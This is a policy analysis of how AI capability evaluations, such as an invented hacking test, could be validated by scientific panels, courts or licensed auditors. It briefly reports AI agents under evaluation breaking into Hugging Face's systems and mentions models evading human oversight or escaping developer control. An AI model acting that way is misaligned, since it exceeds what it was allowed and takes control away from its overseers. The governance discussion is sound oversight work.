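| Basic | 21 of 60 (35%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |
| Better | 3 of 60 (5%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

The panel could conclude that the test is valid for this decision with the better tools but not with the basic ones. Like PCAST, it should also give an upper limit for the error rate. For three misses in 60 verdicts, that limit is about 12% if the verdicts are independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the verdicts cover only five models, and a sixth might behave differently.

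The panel could score the same results twice, counting refusals first as successes and then as failures, and report how many verdicts changed. It would state what the study didn't cover, such as agents that work for days, and which events should trigger a new review. It should leave the legislature to decide whether missing 5% of dangerous models is acceptable.

### Summarising and validating

A study like this is far beyond what the Safety Report or the UN panel does. The UN General Assembly asks its panel to synthesise and analyse existing research. If nobody has compared a hacking test with attacks on realistic networks, the panel can only report that the evidence is missing. The panel also has many other subjects to cover. Its preliminary report dealt with seven broad areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary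 report on AI governance* (2026).

A panel need not run the experiments itself. PCAST didn't, yet it reached specific verdicts by setting a standard of evidence and comparing each method with it. Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the work on AI evaluations in a similar way. Research or measurement institutes would run validation studies and publish the protocols and findings, evaluators would justify their choice of method, and an oversight body would decide whether that justification was good enough. A scientific panel could advise on that decision, but someone would still have to pay for the validation studies.

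A panel can also hide disagreement by looking for wording that all its members can accept. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors to the Safety Report differ on some points. A regulator deciding on a fine needs to know whether a method passed by 58 votes to 2 or by 31 to 29. The EU rules require the panel's opinions to be public, with exceptions for confidential material, but they don't mention dissents. The panel could fix this by adopting rules of procedure that require it to publish votes and minority opinions.

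Agreement between panels can also mislead, because their members overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU panel. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including Bengio, wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. If all three bodies endorsed a method, a regulator should not treat their agreement as three independent opinions.

### Who chooses the experts

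Governments have a say in who sits on all three bodies. The UN panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN entities, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Politics still entered the final decision. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Mexico regretted that the list had gone to a vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

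The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the balance in such bodies as fragile. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. This tension matters less when the question is a test's error rate than in a broad report on AI and society, because the answer leaves less room for political judgement.

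In the EU, the panel depends on the regulator it advises. The Commission appoints the members and chooses who works on each task. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. This dependence would be awkward if the panel had to judge a test that the AI Office had designed and wanted to use against a developer. The panel still has some protection, since it can start work on its own initiative and most of its opinions must be public. PCAST also shows that advisers can embarrass the government that appointed them, since the White House had appointed its members and the Justice Department rejected their report.

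Ties to developers are harder to avoid because so few outsiders have tested frontier models. The EU panel includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both former OpenAI employees. Its rules cover members' current jobs and contracts but do not explicitly cover their employers' contracts. An expert whose employer tests models for developers might therefore be eligible, but would have to declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise their independence. The UN panel's rules require members to disclose such ties but do not ban them, and encourage private companies to contribute money.

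Excluding everyone with a past connection to AI developers could leave a panel without enough practical experience. Forensic practitioners complained that PCAST lacked experience of their work, and AI developers could say the same of a panel of academics only. A more practical rule would let former employees give evidence on methods their old company had designed or relied on, but not vote on them. Most of the EU panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission, so enough members should still be able to vote.

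### Advice that regulators can ignore

A panel can be right and still change nothing. The Justice Department rejected PCAST's main recommendations, and the AI Office can close an alert from the EU panel. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has even less influence. Its September 2026 brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, covers an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief warns that stopping the incident does not prove that people can reliably control such agents, but no government or company has to respond to it.

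A good reason to keep scientific advice separate from enforcement is that a panel that imposed fines would have to weigh legal and political consequences, and developers would try harder to influence its members. The law can still give the panel's advice weight, for example by barring a regulator from using a method until the panel has reviewed it, or by making the regulator explain any disagreement in public.

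In the United States, a committee of federal agencies called ICCVAM evaluates new methods for testing chemical safety, especially those that could replace or reduce animal testing, with help from independent scientists. Under a law passed in 2000, agencies have 180 days to respond to the committee's recommendations. An agency must adopt a recommended test unless it finds, for instance, that the test is inadequate for its needs.

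Under a similar rule for AI, the regulator in the invented case could still use the basic tools after the panel found that they missed 35% of dangerous models. But it would have to explain why, and anyone who challenged the decision in court could use the panel's findings as evidence.

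## The case for leaving the judgement to courts

Courts will have some say over evaluation methods no matter which body certifies them, because a developer that loses a dispute with a regulator can usually ask a judge to overturn the decision. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would go much further and have a court decide whether the government could block a model.

There is a good case for trusting judges with this decision. They don't sell models, build tests, or work for the agency that wants to use the result. Both sides can present evidence and question the other's experts, and the judge normally has to give reasons that a higher court can check.

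Courts can also order disclosure where a scientific panel could only ask for it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, to let the defence examine the source code in confidence. A judge could similarly order an AI developer to hand over the logs of its model's failed hacking attempts.

A court rules on a method only when a real dispute depends on it, so it spends no time on tests that nobody uses, and it knows which model and which legal consequence are at stake. But neither side knows beforehand whether the court will accept the test.

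An evaluation can come before a court in two ways. A party can offer the result as expert evidence in a trial, or a regulator may have to defend a decision it based on the result. American judges are supposed to examine the method much more closely in a trial than when they review a regulator's decision.

### Daubert and Rule 702

The leading American case on expert evidence is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested five factors, which judges can adapt to the case:

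1. whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication
3. its known or potential error rate
4. whether there are standards controlling how people use it
5. whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets the conditions for admitting expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the court, and the opinion must rest on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An amendment in December 2023 made explicit that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these conditions, because some judges had been admitting doubtful evidence and leaving juries to decide how much weight to give it.

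### The hacking test in a trial

Suppose the regulator in the invented case sues the developer for failing to add safeguards. The regulator's expert plans to testify that the model scored 68% with the better tools, and the developer asks the judge to exclude this testimony.

The judge would first ask whether anyone had tested the method. The panel's imagined study would show that a score of 60% means serious help for attackers, whereas just running the hacking tasks on many models would not show this.

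Peer review would be a weak point because the tasks are secret. The regulator could still have published its protocol and validation results, and the judge could let the developer's experts see the tasks under a confidentiality order.

The same study would give the regulator an error rate to present in court. *Daubert* sets no maximum error rate, so the judge would have to decide whether this one was low enough.

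A fixed list of tools and a written rule on refusals would count as standards controlling the method, but a vague phrase such as "tools appropriate to the threat" would count for much less.

General acceptance is the factor most likely to mislead. Few people test frontier models, and if most of them used the basic tools, the less accurate version of the test could look like the accepted one.

Rule 702 would also limit the expert's testimony. The interval around 68% extends just below the 60% threshold, so the expert could report the score but should not tell the jury that the model's underlying success rate is certainly above the threshold.

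The judge might well admit both the 68% result and the testimony of the developer's expert, who got 52%. The official notes to Rule 702 allow for experts reaching contradictory results by competing methods. Admitting evidence means only that the jury may consider it, which falls well short of certifying the method behind it.

The ruling also does not bind other trial judges. Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an appeals court overturns a decision on expert evidence only if the trial judge abused their discretion. So one judge could admit the hacking test and another could exclude it, and both rulings could survive an appeal.

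### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 is about witnesses. It is less clear what applies when a party presents a computer's output without a human expert, according to papers prepared for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025). That could happen with an AI evaluation if a program ran the tasks, a language model graded them and the regulator submitted the report without calling an expert.

The version of the rule in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* would require a judge to find that machine-generated output meets the conditions of Rule 702, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence. The American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant, while the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group,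 thought it too broad.

After the public comments, the advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, and in June its parent committee sent it back for more study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that a smaller conference on the draft was due in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

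The delay probably matters little for disputes about frontier models. With so much at stake, both sides would almost certainly call experts, and Rule 702 would apply anyway.

### When a regulator has already decided

A regulator that can act by itself runs the test, orders the safeguards and explains why, without having to persuade a jury. If the developer sues, an American court mostly asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation.

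Courts are especially reluctant to overrule scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), environmentalists challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to assume, when licensing reactors, that certain buried waste would never leak in significant amounts. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption, although nobody could prove it, and said that a court reviewing such a prediction must generally be "at its most deferential". The Court repeated the phrase in a 2025 case about a railway in Utah.

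In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous laws themselves, ending a 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Courts still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency.

Suppose the law in the invented case requires evaluators to use "tools available to attackers". The judge would now decide afresh whether "attackers" includes foreign intelligence services, because that is a question of law. But whether criminal groups use network scanners is a question of fact, and the judge would probably accept the regulator's answer if decent evidence supported it. A developer's lawyers would therefore try to present as much of the dispute as possible as a question of law.

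The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that *Loper Bright* and the *Slaughter* decision together constrain the expertise and independence of federal agencies. For evaluation methods, *Loper Bright* limits an agency's say over what the law requires a test to show much more than its say over whether the test shows it.

Deference also protects regulators from judges' mistakes. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), a federal appeals court struck down a ban on a type of foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The court had some good reasons, including that exposure had been measured mostly in homes whose occupants had complained. But it also objected that the cancer estimate would have been drastically different if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed tumours in the main study. About 100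 of the 240 rats at the relevant dose had developed tumours. Chance would typically change that count by about 8, so a difference of 20 was unlikely.

### Manifest error in the EU

EU courts also limit their review when an institution has made a complex technical assessment. They check for "manifest error", misuse of powers and breaches of procedure, but don't substitute their own scientific opinion. They do check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion.

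The EU banned an antibiotic in animal feed even though its scientific committee saw no immediate risk. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the court upheld the ban but said that an institution that departs from its experts' advice must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. If the AI Office rejected its scientific panel's opinion of a hacking test, a developer could ask the court to apply the same principle.

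A regulatory decision can fail this test. In 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer. The classification depended on a study in which rats breathed the dust. When the EU's expert committee assessed that study, it used a particle density that ignored how the particles clump together, and so underestimated how far the dust had clogged the rats' lungs. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in August 2025. A court could likewise reject a hacking test with an equally basic fault, such as a scoring program that marked failures as successes, but probably would not reject one over a debatable choice of tools.

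The EU AI Act, however, gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines on providers of general-purpose models, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. They could reduce a fine because the evaluation method was uncertain, even if they found no manifest error in it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Under the draft that Politico published on 16 October 2026, a judge would decide afresh instead of deferring. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

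Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that one court in Washington would hear these cases, and that its first order could suspend a model for 45 days.

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline in June, the government gave no official explanation, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process "grounded in technical facts", according to S&P Global. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would at least have had to tell a judge what its evidence was.

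Critics object that the draft would make dangerous models too hard to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it would require the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

That second gap matters more for evaluation methods. In the hypothetical case, nobody would have ruled on the debugger and the network scanner before Commerce went to court, so a judge would have to choose between 52% and 68% during an emergency. Even 68% would show only that the model was good at hacking, and Commerce would still have to prove that a disaster was imminent.

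The draft will probably change. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that it put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws.

### The suit to halt frontier development

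Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair competition, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems.

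Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with warnings from executives and with incidents such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, rather than with test scores. By mid-November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

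If the case reaches a hearing on the evidence, the companies will probably use evaluations to argue that they can control their models. Rule 702 wouldn't apply, because the case is in state court. For a new scientific technique, California judges ask whether the relevant scientists generally accept it, which could be hard to show for a test that is only a few months old.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI capability or safety evaluation is sound. Anthropic's case against the US Department of War is about restrictions on a supplier, not a test method. Anthropic argued that the department's action against it was arbitrary and lacked support in the record, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), which concerned an AI tool rather than a test of an AI model, a Washington state judge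 refused to admit a video that a defence expert had sharpened with AI, because video analysts did not generally accept the technique.

### What courts did with forensic methods

Judges have applied *Daubert* to forensic science for more than 30 years, and their record is poor. The National Research Council found in a 2009 report that trial judges in published criminal cases rarely excluded or restricted the prosecution's expert evidence. Most rulings go unpublished, so nobody has a complete count.

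Bite marks are the worst example. By the time PCAST rejected the method in 2016, courts had almost always admitted it for four decades. Many relied on *People v. Marx* (1975), in which a California appeals court allowed bite-mark evidence while acknowledging that it had no established scientific basis. The marks in that case were unusually clear, but later courts cited *Marx* when the marks were much less clear, and then cited one another. The Mississippi Supreme Court upheld Eddie Lee Howard's murder conviction in 2006 despite a challenge to the bite-mark evidence. It overturned the conviction in 2020, 26 years after a dentist first testified against him.

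Even a sceptical judge can find it hard to resist a familiar method. In January 2002, Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, barred fingerprint examiners from telling a jury that two prints matched, partly because nobody knew how often examiners were wrong. He reversed himself two months later, partly because he had seen no evidence that the FBI's examiners made too many mistakes. That reasoning in effect left the defence to prove that the method was unreliable. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 should make such reasoning harder to defend.

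Scientific criticism has had some effect. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury that bullets came from a particular gun. The examiner could say only that the marks were consistent with that gun. Other courts have set similar limits, though many still admit the evidence.

A favourable ruling on an AI test could mislead later courts in the same way. If a judge accepted the hacking test in 2027, lawyers could cite that decision in 2029, when the test might be saturated or its tasks might have leaked.

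AI cases could also go the opposite way, because AI developers can afford good experts and many criminal defendants cannot. The law professor Michael Risinger reviewed cases from the 1990s and found that criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the prosecution's experts, whereas defendants in civil cases usually won theirs. A wealthy developer might therefore persuade a judge to exclude a sound test because it was new.

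### Help for judges

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets judges appoint their own experts instead of relying on those the parties hire. In 1996, a federal judge handling thousands of claims about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the research. Two years later, they reported finding no good evidence linking the implants to the immune diseases at issue. In the invented case, a court's expert could rerun the hacking test with both sets of tools and explain to the judge why the scores differed.

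Few judges use their power to appoint an expert. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center in the early 1990s, only about one in five federal judges had ever done so, and most of those had done it only once. Many thought appointing an expert would interfere with the parties' right to present their own case.

An appointed expert may not settle the matter either. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a trial judge appointed two experts to examine STRmix, another program for interpreting mixed DNA, and then excluded its result. The sample contained DNA from three people, and the defendant had supposedly contributed 7% of it. PCAST had approved such software for three-person mixtures only where the person in question contributed at least 20%. In 2021, an appeals court let the evidence in, citing published studies and a low rate of false matches.

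Specialised courts are a more lasting solution. In Germany's Federal Patent Court, judges trained in science or engineering sit alongside legally trained judges, and Europe's Unified Patent Court has technically qualified judges too. An AI court could recruit people who had run evaluations and give them clearance to see classified tasks. Sending every case to one court, as the Anthropic draft proposes, would also prevent two trial judges from reaching opposite conclusions about the same test. But patent courts build their knowledge over hundreds of cases, and with so few frontier developers, an AI court might hear only one or two a year.

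## The case for licensed evaluators under an oversight board

A court rules on an evaluation method only after someone has relied on it. Licensing could allow earlier scrutiny. The work could be split so that one body writes the requirements for evaluation methods, another licenses and inspects evaluators, private evaluators run the tests, and the government acts on the results. Proposals often call the evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

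Each of the other candidates does part of the job well. A standards committee can write requirements but doesn't inspect the people who apply them, and a scientific panel can expose a bad test but can't withdraw a licence. Splitting the work would give each task to a body suited to it and let the bodies check one another. That check is missing when the NSA sets the threshold on a secret benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

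Private evaluators could also add capacity. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that society should not rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, staff and agility. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they know the field well but could gain from a larger market for evaluations.

### The model from company accounts

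Most of these proposals borrow from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes the standards for their audits, inspects their work and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its standards and budget.

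Inspections are the best reason to copy the oversight system for auditors. In 2023, inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But all the inspected firms were registered, so registration alone had not ensured good work.

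The PCAOB is only one part of the system for company accounts. Another private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the rules for measuring things like revenue and debt.

| Task | Company accounts | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Define how to measure | FASB | No settled body |
| License and inspect the checkers | PCAOB | The proposed oversight board |
| Do the checking | Audit firms | IVOs |
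| Enforce the law | SEC | A government regulator |

Accountants can check a company's revenue figure against a rule for calculating it, but evaluators have no equivalent rule on which tools to give a model when testing its hacking ability. An AI version of the PCAOB could therefore inspect evaluators carefully and still have no agreed measure to hold them to, unless someone also set evaluation standards, as the FASB does for accounting.

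### Who would approve the methods

The idea of an oversight board for AI auditors predates the current concern about frontier models. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho compared auditing systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make the companies behind algorithms accountable. Much also depended on institutional arrangements, such as who vetted the auditors, what access they got and what happened after they found a problem. Their suggestions included an audit oversight board.

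In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues developed a version for frontier AI. Policymakers would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level, AAL-1, is roughly the best of current practice, and at the highest, AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

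Auditors would follow a standardised process but choose their own methods, metrics and criteria, so a developer could not insist on a test that makes its model look good. However, unless the board's standards covered the choice of hacking test, each auditor would choose its own, and two accredited auditors could still disagree about the debugger.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse in September 2026. It would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks and standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could then no longer pick the auditor with the most convenient test. None of the proposal's four main recommendations makes approving evaluation methods a separate job, but the clearinghouse could include requirements for methods in its accreditation standards. It would then be judging methods as well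 as auditors.

Kalkar and colleagues address methods most directly. In their November 2026 design, a standards-setting body would define the minimum requirements for an evaluation, including approved testing methods and acceptable ways of handling uncertainty. Separate institutes would validate the methods, and the oversight body would check each evaluator's choice of method.

The standards-setter would then approve methods in general, and the oversight body would judge whether a method suited a particular evaluation. The oversight body would not run evaluations itself, because it would then be inspecting its own work. Kalkar and colleagues' main model, the PCAOB, both writes auditing standards and inspects auditors against them, but they would give those two jobs to separate bodies.

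*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes a fund that would set qualifications for assessors and list approved evaluation methods, with input from industry, academia and non-profits. The fund would revise the list as the technology changed. It could enforce the list by refusing to pay for unapproved tests.

### Starting with what evaluators can measure

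An oversight body created today would have few validated methods to require. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want standards-setters to begin by requiring only the evaluation criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably, and to make the others mandatory as methods for measuring them mature.

Licensing would develop in the same way. For now, the oversight body would check an evaluator's technical skill, subject knowledge and quality controls. A small firm might need only detailed protocols and declarations of interests, not a compliance department. Once a method had been validated for a type of evaluation, the licence would require evaluators to use it. Each licence would cover a defined category of work, so an evaluator of classroom tutoring software would need a separate licence to test a model's hacking ability. Specialists could form a consortium, with one organisation answerable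 for the whole evaluation.

For the invented hacking test, the board could immediately require repeated runs, a full record of the prompts and tools, and a measure of how closely graders agree. It could require proof that a score predicts success in real attacks only after something like the imagined panel's study with professional hackers.

One drawback of phasing in the requirements is that the criteria that are easiest to measure may not be the most important. For example, public benchmarks barely test whether a model would evade human oversight, so an evaluator could meet every current requirement without testing for it. Kalkar and colleagues would make evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. Evaluators could also return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a developer could not get a pass by withholding information. Regulators would still need a rule for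 what happens to a model after such a finding, because a developer might prefer it to a bad score if it had no consequences.

Someone also has to decide when a criterion is ready to become compulsory. That decision amounts to certifying a method, and a standards body that relies on consensus could delay it for years.

### The invented cyber test under a divided system

Suppose the law keeps the 60% threshold and creates all the bodies that Kalkar and colleagues propose. The standards-setter requires evaluators to give the model the tools a capable criminal group would have. A measurement institute publishes evidence that these tools include a debugger and a network scanner. The oversight board licenses several evaluators for cyber tests, and a fund assigns one of them to the developer.

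Before testing, the evaluator files a plan that states the question, the model version, the methods and the access it needs. If the plan lists only the basic tools, the board can send it back before anyone knows the score. The model would score 52% with those tools and 68% with the better ones.

The evaluator also wants a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The developer objects that this version would be a security risk and offers the logs of the refused tasks instead. An arbitration authority decides whether the logs are enough, and its decision is binding. If the developer still won't cooperate, the evaluator reports which conclusions it could not reach.

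Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as "evidence, not verdicts", so the evaluator would report the score of 68% and the interval around it, and the regulator would apply the law to decide whether the developer owed the safeguards.

The board might review the evaluation months later and accept it, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. If the evaluator had left the network scanner switched off, it would have to repeat the test at its own expense, and it could lose new assignments or its licence for serious or repeated failures. If the evaluator had followed every instruction and the result was still misleading, the method would be at fault, and the board should send its review to the standards-setter and the measurement institute.

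Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these bodies do not exist yet. If a legislature created only the licensing board, it would get the inspections but not the rule about tools.

### What the states have enacted

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, is the most developed licensing law. Summaries of it conflict because the bill changed so much in the legislature. The earliest version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a developer with a certificate was sued, the law would have presumed that it took reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. A later version created a state commission to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs).

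The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes neither the presumption nor the commission. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Kalkar and colleagues mistakenly describe that date as the deadline for IVOs to obtain designation.

Applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks and identify suitable methods, whether they have enough expert staff, and how they handle conflicts of interest. A designated IVO must report on its standards and methods every year. The agency sees the methods, but the law doesn't require it to validate them or approve each one for a particular decision. California could therefore designate an evaluator that proposed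 the basic hacking tools even if no one had ruled that those tools were suitable.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit against a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Auditors must register by 2029. A customer can learn from the register who the auditor is and what rules of conduct apply, but not whether the auditor's tests work.

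Kalkar and colleagues compare these laws with measures elsewhere:

| Measure | Status | Who licenses evaluators | Must developers use one? | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No | Applicants propose their own methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency keeps the register | The law applies to auditors | Registration by 2029 |
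| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Up to five IVOs assess systems against risk standards set by the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No body specified | Yes, for large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | None | No | A state commission studies whether IVOs are feasible and useful |
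| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Audits of frontier models twice a year | Focus on catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Commerce Department | Yes, for very large frontier developers, every six months | CAISI also develops evaluation frameworks and standards |

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement but the weakest system for choosing auditors. A developer could hire a competent, independent firm that uses an unsuitable test, and no licensing body would have reviewed the firm beforehand. Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives companies a reason to take part.

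The number of the Connecticut bill is less certain. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the pilot to HB 5222. The Federation of American Scientists cites Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 as a recent law that encourages AI assessment but does not link it to the pilot, so the two bills may be different laws.

Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would have the state's Attorney General license independent verification organizations (IVOs) that volunteered. Unusually, the Attorney General could revoke a licence if the holder's methods became obsolete. Someone would therefore have to keep checking whether a licensed evaluator's tests still worked, though the Attorney General's office would need technical help to do it.

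### The federal bills

The FRONTIER AI Act comes closest to the division of work that advocates of licensed evaluators suggest. CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards, the Commerce Department would license IVOs, and the IVOs would assess the developers. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so one department would control both the standards and the licences. The Great American AI Act draft relies on CAISI even more, since it would make CAISI, which has roughly 30 staff, the main licensing body.

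The small number of developers also makes it harder to copy the PCAOB. If about five developers were each assessed twice a year, a board could inspect all ten or so assessments, whereas the PCAOB has to choose a sample. But if five evaluators shared the work, each would do only two assessments a year, and the board's inspectors would need nearly as much skill as the evaluators. At that scale, a government institute might find it simpler to run the tests itself. Licensing makes more sense if the law also covers the many companies that build products on frontier models, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

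### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

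1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the businesses under audit would help write their own safety standards.

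In December, the companies agreed to dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the one for minimum standards.

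The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise even if their assessments differed greatly in quality. An evaluator might accept a narrow scope, for instance, and customers might mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, transparent methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

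Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules on who qualifies could bring it business. Her objection is still sound, because anyone can check that the accord lacks these definitions. But her remedies would mostly make auditors more trustworthy and their reports clearer. A well-qualified auditor could disclose every detail of a hacking test run with the basic tools, and nobody would have authority under the accord to rule that the tools were wrong.

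### Who answers for a bad method

Dividing the work can make it easy to avoid blame. Suppose a licensed evaluator uses the basic tools, the model scores 52%, and criminals later use the model to break into a hospital network. Everyone involved might have a truthful defense. The standards-setter could say it had asked for "suitable" tools. The evaluator could say the board had accepted its plan. The board could say it had checked the plan against the published requirements, and the regulator could say it had relied on a licensed expert.

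The Grenfell Tower inquiry saw this danger in construction, where it found that responsibility for regulation had become too complex and fragmented, so it wanted a single regulator. The government decided not to let that regulator test products because doing so would create a conflict of interest, and that reasoning supports keeping at least some of the jobs apart.

Supporters of the split can answer that it leaves better evidence of who made which mistake. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, a record would link each finding to the model version, the evidence and the evaluator's decisions. Since findings are only evidence, the regulator would remain responsible for any decision based on them. This makes clear who is responsible for the decision about the model, but not who should have stopped evaluators from using the basic tools.

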